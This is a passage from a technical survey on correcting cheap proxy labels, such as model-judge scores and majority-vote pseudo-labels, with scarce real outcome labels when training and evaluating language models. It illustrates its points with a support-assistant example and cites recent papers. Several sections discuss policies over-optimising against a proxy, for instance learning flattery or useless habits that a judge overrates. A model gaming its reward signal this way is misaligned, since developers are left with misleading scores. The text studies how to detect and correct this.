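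The developer therefore has to keep checking the index against real outcomes as the policy changes. At *The Boston Globe*, Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in who received offers when they deployed their first policy. In the second experiment, most of the offers were new, and there were some signs that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and revenue had changed, so they used only that experiment's data to learn the next policy. The electronics company could similarly give a random share of customers the previous version of its assistant after each update and follow both groups for 30 days. If the new version scored higher on the index but didn't produce more lasting repairs, the company would need to refit the index before training on it again.

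## Correcting many cheap labels with a few outcome labels

A developer who has many proxy labels and a few outcome labels can use the outcome labels to measure how far off the proxy is, then correct the proxy's result on all the other cases. Suppose the electronics company has a model judge that reads each support session and passes or fails it. The judge passes 80% of 10,000 sessions. For 200 other sessions, picked at random, the company also learns whether the repair lasted 30 days. The judge passes 82% of these, but only 70% of the repairs lasted. The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected success rate for the 10,000 sessions is 68%.

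### Subtracting the proxy's average error

Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other quantities and to predictions from any machine-learning model. Let f(X) be the proxy label and Y the outcome label, with N cases that have only the first and n cases that have both. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ],

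where X̃ᵢ are the cases without an outcome. On average, the first term equals the proxy's pass rate, and the second equals that pass rate minus the true success rate. Subtracting one from the other leaves the true success rate, however bad the proxy is. The variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

The first part is tiny when N is large. The method therefore has a lower variance than the outcome labels alone, which give Var(Y)/n, roughly when the proxy's errors vary less than the outcomes do.

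Suppose the judge wrongly passes 14% of the 200 sessions and wrongly fails 2%, which gives the average error of 12 points. The variance of the error is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the outcome. The standard error falls from 3.2 points with the outcome labels alone to 2.7 points with the correction. Without the judge, the company would need about 280 outcome labels to reach the same standard error, so the 10,000 cheap labels save about 80 outcome labels.

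The estimate is unbiased only under two conditions. The first is that the cases with outcomes come from the same population as the rest. Suppose half of all customers answer the follow-up call, and the judge overestimates the success rate by 12 points for their sessions and 20 points for the others. The average error is then 16 points and the true success rate is 64%, but the company would report 68% because it would subtract only the 12 points it measured.

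The second condition is that the proxy was not trained on the outcome labels used to correct it. If the company had trained its judge on the 200 sessions, the judge might have memorised them. Its measured error would then be zero, and the company would leave the judge's pass rate on new sessions uncorrected. The company could train the judge on half of the 200 and measure its error on the other half, but this wastes labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead train several models, each on all but one part of the labelled data, and measure each model's error on the part left out of its training. They report that this consistently gives more precise results than a single split.

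Even when both conditions hold, the method removes only the difference between the proxy and the outcome label, so the corrected rate would still not account for settings that a factory reset erased.

### How much weight the proxy deserves

The same estimate can be written as 70% + (80% − 82%). The judge's pass rate suggests that the 200 sessions went slightly better than the rest, so the company lowers its 70% by two points. But the judge is often wrong, so two points may be too much. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the original method, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ that the analyst chooses to minimise the estimate's variance. A weight of 0 leaves out the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. According to the paper, the tuned version is essentially never worse than either.

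The weight matters most when the proxy is poor. If the judge chose each label by coin toss, the original method would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 4.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency. That is true of the tuned version, but in the original method poor predictions can make the estimate less precise.

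*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight for pass-or-fail labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.70, which gives an estimate of 68.6% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The cheap labels are then worth about 110 outcome labels instead of 80. The paper also shows that, with large samples, using the best weight is equivalent to replacing each cheap label with the success rate it indicates. The repair lasted in 136 of the 164 sessions the judge passed (83%) and in four of the 36 it failed (11%). Counting each pass among the 10,000 sessions as 0.83 and each fail as 0.11 also gives 68.6%.

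An older method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator from epidemiology, works in the opposite direction, starting from the judge's pass rate for each outcome. The judge passes 97% of the sessions where the repair lasted and 47% of those where it did not. If the true success rate is θ, the judge should pass 0.97θ + 0.47(1 − θ) of all sessions. Setting this equal to the judge's overall pass rate of 80% gives θ = 66%.

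| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80% | 0.4 |
| Outcome labels alone | 70% | 3.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 66% | 4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 68% | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 68.6% | 2.6 |

The uncorrected judge gives the worst estimate despite having the smallest standard error. Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge, because it divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates (about 0.50), which doubles the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

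More proxy labels would hardly help. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and outcome, n outcome labels combined with unlimited proxy labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) outcome labels alone. The correlation in the example is 0.60, so the 200 outcome labels can be as informative as at most about 314, and the tuned method already reaches 310. Making each outcome label as informative as ten would require a correlation of about 0.95. The company would therefore gain much more from a better judge than from another 10,000 judgements.

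### Correcting a gradient

Training requires knowing which kinds of reply the judge overrates, not just the average success rate. Subtracting 12 points from every score would change nothing, because the advantage compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs, so the constant cancels out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the subtraction to the gradient of a loss, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. If g(X, Y) is the gradient from one case, the corrected gradient is

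(1/N) Σ g(X̃ᵢ, f(X̃ᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ [g(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) − g(Xⱼ, f(Xⱼ))].

The first term is the loss on the proxy labels for all cases, and the second adds the change from using real outcomes on the cases that have them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, but for any fixed parameters the corrected gradient is still right on average, by the same argument as for the success rate.

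Suppose half of the assistant's replies end with a warm goodbye, which has no effect on repairs.

| | With goodbye | Without goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, 10,000 sessions | 90% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate, 200 sessions | 92% | 72% |
| Repairs that lasted, 200 sessions | 70% | 70% |
| Corrected success rate | 68% | 68% |

Training on the judge alone would strongly favour goodbyes. The correction removes this incentive, but imprecisely. The corrected difference between the two kinds of reply has a standard error of about 5 points, so the company could not tell a useless habit from one that adds 5 points. Rarer habits are even harder to measure. If 1% of replies contain flattery, the 200 sessions include only about two such replies. The correction is still unbiased, but any one sample may contain no flattery, or a single case may shift the correction too far.

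The weights in the formula add to the noise. With 10,000 cheap labels and 200 outcomes, each session with an outcome counts 50 times as much in the correction as a session with a cheap label does in the first term. Lowering the weight on the proxy, as *PPI++* does, reduces this noise when the proxy is poor.

### Doubly robust estimates

The correction is closely related to doubly robust estimation, which statisticians developed for missing data. For each case, the analyst computes

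f(X) + (R/e)(Y − f(X)),

where R is 1 if the outcome is available and 0 if not, and e is the probability that it is available. The average is right if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If the company picks sessions at random, it knows e exactly, so the predictions can be as bad as they like. If customers decide whether to answer the phone, the company must estimate e. Suppose 80% of business customers answer and 20% of home customers do. Each business customer's error then counts 1.25 times and each home customer's five times, which restores the right mix. This works only if, within each group, the decision to answer has nothing to do with whether the repair lasted, or if the predictions are right anyway.

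PP-Rank, a method for ranking language models by human preference, uses a corrected gradient of this kind. It was introduced in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and it fits one Bradley-Terry score per model with the same calculation that fits a reward model to comparisons. A model judge predicts preferences for a large pool of prompts, and human votes correct those predictions. Because ranking sites use earlier votes to choose which models to compare, the correction divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair.

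Human votes alone can leave rankings very uncertain. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of a mathematics leaderboard on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. In their synthetic experiments, PP-Rank reduced the cost of reaching a given precision by up to 53%. That saving may not carry over to training a policy with billions of parameters, which is much harder than fitting a short list of scores.

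### When proxy data provably reduces the need for outcomes

Subtraction uses the proxy only to reduce noise. A proxy can save more outcome labels if it teaches the model something that is also true of the target. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives four conditions under which this happens. Its example has a few prescriptions from an experienced doctor (the target) and many from student doctors (the proxy).

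1. The student and the expert sort patients into the same groups. Whenever the expert would treat two patients identically, so would the student, and whenever the expert would treat them differently, so would the student.
2. Every treatment the expert gives to some patient, the student also gives to some patient, though perhaps to the wrong one.
3. A few numbers are enough to describe the student's whole range of responses.
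4. If the student responds to two patients in similar ways, the expert's responses to them do not differ wildly.

The expert's policy then equals the student's policy with a small translation step, called an adapter, in the middle. The developer first trains the whole model on the plentiful proxy preferences, then freezes it and trains only the adapter on the scarce expert preferences.

A proxy can meet these conditions without being accurate. A trainee technician who always recommends the cable fix for driver faults and the driver fix for cable faults is wrong every time, but a few outcome labels would be enough to learn that the two answers should be swapped. A policy trained on thumbs-ups may be right more often and still fail the conditions. If it recommends a restart for both a loose cable and a worn roller, it violates the first condition, and an adapter that sees only its output cannot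 tell the two faults apart. If it flatters every customer, it violates the second, because it never gives the plain reply that the company wants. Zhu and colleagues do not expect the first condition to hold for crowd workers without medical training.

In the theorems, the number of expert labels that is enough for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of what the model must learn. The proxy reduces this dimension from that of a general-purpose description of the prompts to the much smaller dimension of the student's responses. But both theorems give a number of labels that is enough, not the minimum necessary, so the proxy could save fewer labels than the difference between the two numbers. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has recovered the shared parts perfectly.

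Hamsa Bastani's *Predicting with Proxies* reaches a similar conclusion for linear models, for example when an online shop has many clicks but few purchases. The method first estimates how each feature affects clicks, then uses the purchases to estimate only how the effects on purchases differ from those on clicks. This saves data if most features have the same effect on both. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024) gives standard rates for the estimation error. Estimating d unrestricted effects from n cases has an error of about √(d/n), but if only k of the effects are nonzero, the error is about √(k log d / n). If three of 100 features affect clicks and purchases differently, the shop would need roughly a seventh as many purchases for the same error, ignoring constants.

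Xia and Wainwright's own method suits signals that arrive after the decision. When the support assistant writes a reply, it has the customer's question (X) but does not yet have the thumbs-up or the next day's printing (W).

1. On the cases with outcomes, the developer fits a model that predicts the outcome from X and W together.
2. This model supplies a pseudo-label for every case without an outcome.
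3. The developer trains the final predictor on all cases, using X alone.

The first step resembles a surrogate index, but the aim is to predict single cases rather than estimate a treatment effect. Xia and Wainwright prove that the final error is at most about the error that a full set of real outcomes would give, plus a term for the inaccuracy of the pseudo-labels. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method never subtracts that inaccuracy, so a systematic error in the first step stays in the final predictor. They also find that probabilities can work better as pseudo-labels than yes-or-no answers. In the support example, for instance, rounding 0.83 up to 1 and 0.11 down to 0 gives back the judge's original labels and its uncorrected 80%.

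### Spreading rewards to similar cases

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudo-labels in reinforcement learning when only 20% of the training questions have known answers. Before training, the policy attempts each of those questions eight times, and the system records whether each attempt is correct. It stores the questions, reasoning and answers in a graph that links each question to the seven most similar ones. A neural network learns from this graph to predict whether an attempt is correct. The policy then trains on real rewards for the 20% and on the network's predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, for the other 80%.

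The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks of mathematics, question answering and programming. The last column shows the performance gap recovered, which is the cheaper method's gain as a share of the gain from labelling everything.

| Policy | Only the 20% | MemReward | All real rewards | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 69% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 39% |

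Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reaches about 97% of the fully labelled score in both cases. But the larger model already reaches 96% without any predicted rewards, so the share of the gap recovered is more informative. When human preferences supplied the reward, MemReward recovered 29% of the gap. The 20% label budget also excludes the 2,217 validation questions whose real labels every method used to choose the final model. There were about twice as many of these as labelled training questions.

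One of the paper's tests makes it unclear why the method works. The researchers flipped each predicted reward with a set probability and left the real rewards unchanged. At 50%, the predicted rewards were random, yet the smaller model's score fell by only one point, to 67.1. It kept about four-fifths of its gain over the baseline, which trained on the labelled 20% alone. Luo and colleagues credit the real rewards with keeping training on course, but the baseline had the same real rewards. The baseline may have overfitted, since under the published settings it repeats each labelled question about 47 times, while MemReward repeats each question about nine times. For this model, most of the benefit does not seem to depend on accurate predictions.

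The predictions can still hurt performance. When the researchers flipped 70% of them, so that most were wrong, the score fell by ten points. On the larger model, rewarding the policy's most confident answers gave a score of 72.6, worse than using the labelled questions alone.

### Why a correction goes out of date

A correction measures the proxy's average error on one policy's outputs, so it can become wrong when training changes those outputs. Suppose the company trains its assistant on the judge's scores after subtracting the same 12 points from each, and goodbyes spread from half of the replies to 90%. The judge now passes 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88% of sessions, which the old correction reduces to 76%. The true success rate is still 68%, because adding a goodbye does not make a session more successful. The company would report an 8-point gain that does not exist, even though the judge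 treats each kind of reply as before.

A correction that accounted for goodbyes would avoid this error, but it could not cover habits that the old policy never had. Training also increases whatever the corrected score still overrates, so the drift is not random. Suppose 20 independent habits each occur in half of the replies and have no effect on repairs. If the estimated effect of each habit has a standard error of 5 points, the most overrated habit will seem to add about 10 points, and the policy will learn it. Reusing the same 200 sessions for many updates therefore breaks the condition that the correction must be independent of what it corrects. The estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance, but not for one that training has selected using those labels.

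A judge's accuracy can vary considerably with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges mark answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured the share of right answers each judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1 on this measure and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one comparison, applying a single Rogan-Gladen correction to both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign. In simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction could leave scores further from the truth than no correction. Because Gemma and Qwen are separate models, the judge's accuracy may differ more between them than between two stages of one policy in a short training run.

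*MemReward* offers some evidence that a predictor can stay accurate through a short training run. Luo and colleagues did not update their predictor after training began, and its accuracy on the larger policy's new attempts was 74.9% in the first third of training and 77.3% in the last. But the trained policy answers about 77% of test questions correctly. If it does about as well on the training questions, a predictor that called every attempt correct would score about the same, so the predictions could have become less useful even though their accuracy held steady. Luo and colleagues leave to later work the problems of systematic errors and policies that learn to exploit the predictor.

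A developer can keep the correction current by collecting outcomes for a random sample of each new version's outputs and remeasuring the proxy's error. Because of the 30-day wait, the company's correction is always based on a version of the assistant at least a month old, unless the company pauses training until the results arrive. A better judge reduces the number of outcomes needed in each round, but some are still necessary. Sargent and colleagues prove a version of this for rankings, where valid results require some continued random sampling of human votes unless the judge is perfect.

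## Deciding how many costly labels to buy, for which cases and when

The corrections described so far start from a given number of outcome labels on randomly chosen cases. A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how to split it between proxy and outcome labels, which cases to buy outcome labels for, and whether to buy them all before training starts.

### How many correct labels

Mallen and Belrose looked for the best way to divide a budget between correct labels, which they assumed cost $1 each, and weak labels from a half-billion-parameter model, which they assumed cost $0.10 each. For each budget, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures to find which gave the highest accuracy on new questions. The table shows averages across three sets of questions about everyday situations, converted to yes-or-no form. The spending column is calculated from the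 share of labels, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Best weak share of labels | Weak share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes based on whether the developer can afford to train the model nearly to convergence, the point after which more labels of the same kind hardly help.

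- **Quantity-dominant.** The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind. A budget of $65 buys 650 weak labels or 65 correct ones, and the 650 teach the model more.
- **Mixed.** The developer can afford enough weak labels to approach convergence but too few correct ones. The weak labels take the model most of the way, and after that a dollar does more good if it buys a correct label.
- **Quality-dominant.** The developer can afford enough correct labels to approach convergence, so money spent on weak labels is wasted.

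The paper's text has the quality-dominant regime beginning at $1,024, but in its table the best mixture for $1,025 still contains 30% weak labels. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, since those weak labels take only about 4% of the budget. The results in the text are averaged over five sets of questions, and those in the table over three.

The dollar figures don't carry over to other models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. A developer with a strong model and a familiar task might therefore skip weak labels. Better prompts can also replace some labels. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy from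 70% to 75% on a $65 budget, but made no difference on a $257 budget.

Mallen and Belrose think that fine-tuning on these tasks mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. The electronics company may need more outcome labels than their figures suggest, because no model can have learned in advance which repairs will last on a new printer. The assumed price of a weak label also leaves out the cost of training the small model that produces it. That model was first trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would cost $8,000 at the paper's prices. A company avoids this cost if it uses clicks or an existing model judge, but not if it must first train a judge.

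### Which cases to label

Buying labels for the cases where the model is least sure brought no clear gain in one test. After the weak stage of training, Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions on which the model's probability was closest to 50%. At a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, which is within the margins of error, and there was no gain at larger budgets.

Choosing cases well could matter more in reinforcement learning, where training on a wrong label can lead the model to produce more wrong labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems using majority-vote pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, as it did in most of the majority-voting runs by Rahman and colleagues. The pseudo-labels were already becoming less accurate before the collapse. When the researchers removed every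 wrong pseudo-label from training, the policy stayed stable, so wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause.

Some wrong pseudo-labels do more damage than others. The policy writes eight answers to each problem. Let Ã be the list of the eight advantages under the pseudo-label and A the list under the correct answer. Wang and colleagues define the corrective advantage gap as

‖A − Ã‖,

the square root of the summed squared differences. Its size depends on how the eight answers divide.

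| The policy's eight answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| The most common answer is correct | 0 |
| All eight agree on a wrong answer | 0 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, and the other three are also wrong | 2.83 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, and one of the others is correct | 4.88 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, and the other three are correct | 5.66 |

If the policy never solves the problem, the correct answer only prevents a harmful update. If a minority of the policy's answers are correct, it also reinforces those answers. The gap is largest when a correct label would reverse every advantage. It is zero when all eight answers make the same mistake, because identical rewards produce no update under either label. Selecting problems by this gap therefore never buys a label for the policy's most confident errors.

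The developer can't calculate the gap without the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues propose CARE, a method that predicts the gap.

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 64 problems, and a majority vote gives each problem a pseudo-label.
2. A reliability classifier estimates the probability that each pseudo-label is correct. Its inputs include the split of the votes, the lengths of the answers and the policy's internal activations. The most reliable pseudo-labels stay in training, usually for 25% of the problems.
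3. For the remaining problems, a value classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which gives an expected gap. The developer buys correct answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. The other problems, usually 55% of the batch, are left out of the update.
5. The policy trains on the bought answers at full strength and on each kept pseudo-label in proportion to its estimated reliability. Both classifiers then learn from the bought answers.

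The next table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen model. In the two rows where 20% of the labels are correct answers, majority votes supply the other 80%.

| Training labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
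| 20% correct, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% correct | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE recovered 91%, 85% and 95% of the gain that full labelling produced over the untrained model. Majority votes alone, which are free, recovered 70%, 66% and 58%. Buying 20% of the answers at random added almost nothing to that, so a developer could spend a fifth of the full labelling budget for almost no benefit.

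CARE even beat selection by the true gap, which CARE can only estimate. This is probably because CARE drops doubtful pseudo-labels, while the true-gap version trained on every remaining vote, right or wrong. The competing methods all improved when Wang and colleagues trained them on their bought answers alone. CARE still beat most of them, but much of its lead in the table therefore comes from dropping bad labels rather than from choosing which answers to buy. Better evidence that selection helps is that CARE did worse when it bought answers at random among the same doubtful problems.

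The differences were larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Training the largest model on majority votes lowered its score from 12.4 to 9.4, and buying 20% of the answers at random raised that only to 10.5. CARE reached 91.0, close to the 92.7 from full labelling. For the smallest model, CARE was set to keep no pseudo-labels, so the model trained only on the bought 20%. It scored 21.0, compared with 20.9 for full labelling.

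Wang and colleagues also varied the budget for the smallest model on mathematics, where buying 40% of the answers worked as well as buying all of them. These percentages understate what the method requires. The researchers set by hand the share of pseudo-labels to keep for each model and task, and aimed for the best checkpoint of each run, which a developer can't identify without more correct labels.

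CARE also needs its labels within each training step. Two passes through the 17,398 training problems take about 540 steps, so if every step had to wait 30 days for outcomes, the run would last about 45 years. CARE also has to grade all eight attempts at a problem against one correct answer, and the electronics company's outcomes can't be used that way. CARE therefore suits labels that are expensive but quick to get, such as an expert's answer.

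### Choosing solutions for step-by-step labels

Labelling the steps of a solution takes more work than checking its final answer, and selecting which solutions to label can reduce that work too. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. They gave the model many output heads, which are small final layers that share the rest of the network but start from different random values. Each head estimates the probability that a step is correct.

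An average close to 50% across the heads is one sign of uncertainty, and disagreement between them is another. In the best version, a solution qualified for labelling if the average confidence in any step was below 95% or the standard deviation between heads was above 0.005. The check stopped at the first step that the model judged wrong, because steps after a mistake are hard to label. The reward model did not train on the remaining solutions, even with its own guesses as labels.

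On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this rule matched the accuracy of full labelling with half the labels, and at that budget it beat random selection by 3.3%. Using only one of the two signs worked less well. The researchers chose the thresholds from 12 combinations after seeing the results, which favours the method somewhat, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

They then applied the trained model to more than a million new solutions and labelled the 563,030 it was uncertain about. In a separate comparison, 256,000 selected solutions again trained a better reward model than 256,000 random ones. The costly labels came from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, so Duan and colleagues measured savings in computing, not experts' time. The same percentage saving would probably be worth far more money if people labelled the steps.

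Buying outcome labels only for cases where the judge has low confidence misses its confident mistakes. If a model that scores customer-support replies rates flattering ones as good with high confidence, this rule will never select them for labelling. The developer also needs outcome labels for some high-confidence cases, at least to measure how often the judge is wrong there.

### Setting a limit on the number of wrong labels

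*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses such a sample to decide how many labels to buy. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, α. The procedure then finds a level of uncertainty below which the cheap labels are good enough.

Suppose the electronics company wants to label 10,000 past sessions with at most 5% of the labels wrong, and accepts a 5% risk of missing that goal. As in the earlier example, its judge is wrong in 16% of sessions, but it now also outputs an uncertainty score.

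1. The company obtains outcomes for 500 random sessions. The judge is wrong in 80 of them.
2. It sorts the 500 by uncertainty. The 300 least uncertain sessions contain 18 of the errors, and the other 200 contain 62.
3. Keeping the judge's labels for the least uncertain 60% would therefore leave errors in about 18/500, or 3.6%, of all sessions. With a margin for sampling error, the upper limit is 3.6% + 1.645 × 0.83%, or just under 5%.
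4. The company keeps the judge's labels for about 6,000 sessions and obtains outcomes for the rest. Including the first sample, it needs about 4,300 outcomes instead of 10,000.

The company does not need a stricter margin to check many cut-offs, each with its own upper limit. Checking many limits normally requires one, because it raises the chance that at least one limit is too low. But here, the number of errors can only grow as the company keeps more of the judge's labels, so there is a single cut-off at which errors first exceed 5%. The company can end up above 5% only if the upper limit at that cut-off is too low, which has a probability of at most α.

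The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores can reduce the savings. Suppose a judge is always right about scanners but has low confidence, and is always wrong about printers but has high confidence. The company will then buy outcomes for nearly every scanner session, even though the judge's labels for those sessions are already correct. Candès and colleagues reduce this waste by using a small set of correct labels to adjust the scores within each group of cases.

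When several cheap judges are available, another model, called a router, can send each case to one of them. Candès and colleagues show that choosing the most accurate judge can raise costs, because a judge that is always right but always reports high uncertainty would trigger the purchase of a costly label for every case. They therefore train their router to minimise the expected number of purchases.

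For training, the guarantee's main weakness is that it limits how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. The 5% of labels that remain wrong could all be on flattering replies, and in the best-of-n example flattery did serious damage when only 1% of drafts contained it. Like the bias correction, the guarantee also goes out of date once training changes the assistant's replies.

Choosing cases by uncertainty also complicates the bias correction, which needs representative cases. In this example, the judge is wrong in 31% of the uncertain sessions (62 of 200) but only 6% of the others (18 of 300), so the company should measure the judge's average error on the random sample alone.

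### When to buy them

A developer who buys every costly label before training has labels only for the starting policy's outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead spread the purchases over the training run. Their basic loop has four steps.

1. Train the policy against a proxy.
2. Stop when the proxy's score is still rising but the expert's score has begun to fall.
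3. Collect expert feedback on what the policy now writes.
4. Update the proxy with this feedback and continue training.

The researchers tested the loop on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in a proposed AI safety project. The proxy started as a copy of the policy with instructions for grading. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each output and then scoring it out of 100. To find the largest possible gain, the researchers also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert samples. This raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

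The experiments tested two ways of updating the proxy. One extends its prompt with a rubric, a marking scheme that the expert model wrote from ten graded examples. The other fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores. The table shows how much of the performance gap each method recovered and how many times fewer expert samples it used than direct training.

| Proxy | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving |
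|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Updated by rubric | up to 35% | about 50 times | about 35% | about 30 times |
| Fine-tuned, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Fine-tuned, larger batches | 100% | 3 times | 100% | – |

The figures for the proxy that was never updated are its best results, from just before the expert's scores fell. Rubrics beat those results for stories but not for research plans, and in both tasks almost all the gain came by the first update. Even after fresh feedback, a new rubric usually agreed with the expert less than the original rubric had at the start of training.

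In the rubric runs, the researchers waited for signs of over-optimisation before updating the proxy. To detect them, they bought 100 expert grades after every 50 training steps. They bought hundreds more to compare candidate rubrics, so most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples in the story run were used for checking and very few for the rubrics themselves. The fine-tuned proxies were less prone to over-optimisation, and the researchers updated them every 250 to 800 steps without waiting for such signs. Results did not depend much on the exact interval.

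A fixed schedule suits delayed outcomes much better than CARE does. If the electronics company updated its proxy three times during training, it would wait 30 days each time, or about three months in all. It also wouldn't need to collect the outcomes required to find exactly when the proxy stopped helping.

The first purchase has to be large. Fine-tuning the story proxy on a small number of samples made it agree less with the expert, and reversing this took thousands of samples. The smallest schedule for stories began with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 at each update. A schedule with three times as many samples recovered about the same share of the gap, mainly because training became unstable in later rounds of both schedules.

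Some evidence suggests that later labels are worth more than extra labels from the starting policy. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each successive round to train a new policy from scratch. The proxy that had seen only the starting policy's stories did not recover the whole gap, while those from the next two rounds did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from early in training, but the later proxies stayed closer to the expert as the policy changed. The later proxies had also seen more labels in total, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate timing. Still, Aouad and colleagues found that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a larger first batch is unlikely to have done as well.

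The content of the feedback mattered too. The researchers trained one proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest schedule did. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. The electronics company might learn more from a follow-up call that records why a repair failed than from a yes or no after 30 days.

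These results don't directly measure real outcomes, because the expert was a language model whose score was itself a proxy for good writing or good research. Training directly on that score eventually made the policy's outputs nearly identical, and the researchers stopped it by hand before this went too far. Recovering 100% of the gap therefore means matching the expert score that direct training had reached when it was stopped. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

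### Agreement between advantages

To judge a proxy before training on it, Ye and Benton calculated, for each prompt, the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's advantages for the same outputs, then averaged over prompts. This advantage correlation ignores whether the proxy scores higher or lower overall than the expert, which does not affect training.

The reasoning is that one small training step changes an output's probability roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage. The expected change in the expert's score is then approximately

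η E[R A],

where η is the step size, R the expert's score and A the proxy's advantage. If expert and proxy advantages are positively correlated, the expert's score should rise.

In practice, the estimate usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because policies can fail suddenly, for instance when their outputs become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the correlation accurately also took around 1,000 expert samples. The correlation was more useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, since rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies.

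### Why choosing cases helped in one experiment but not another

Ye and Benton also tested whether careful selection improves the feedback given to a proxy. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they picked five to ten for the proxy's prompt or rubric. They picked either at random, or the outputs on which ten repeated grades by the proxy varied most, or those on which the proxy's advantage differed most from the expert's. Neither alternative to random choice improved the proxy's agreement with the expert, before or after training. This seems to contradict the gains from CARE.

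Uncertainty alone was a poor guide to which labels to buy in both papers' main experiments, which resolves part of the conflict between them. Wang and colleagues also tested simple uncertainty rules, such as buying answers to the problems with the most divided votes. Averaged over the three Qwen models, these rules beat random choice in mathematics by only about 0.2 points.

Ye and Benton differ from CARE on whether it helps to pick the cases where the cheap label is most misleading, though both measure how misleading it is in nearly the same way. For eight answers with correlation ρ between the true and pseudo-label advantages, the squared gap in CARE equals 16(1 − ρ) if neither set of advantages is all zeros. A gap of 4.88 therefore corresponds to a correlation of −0.49. CARE is designed to buy labels where this correlation is most negative, while Ye and Benton looked for large differences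 on single outputs.

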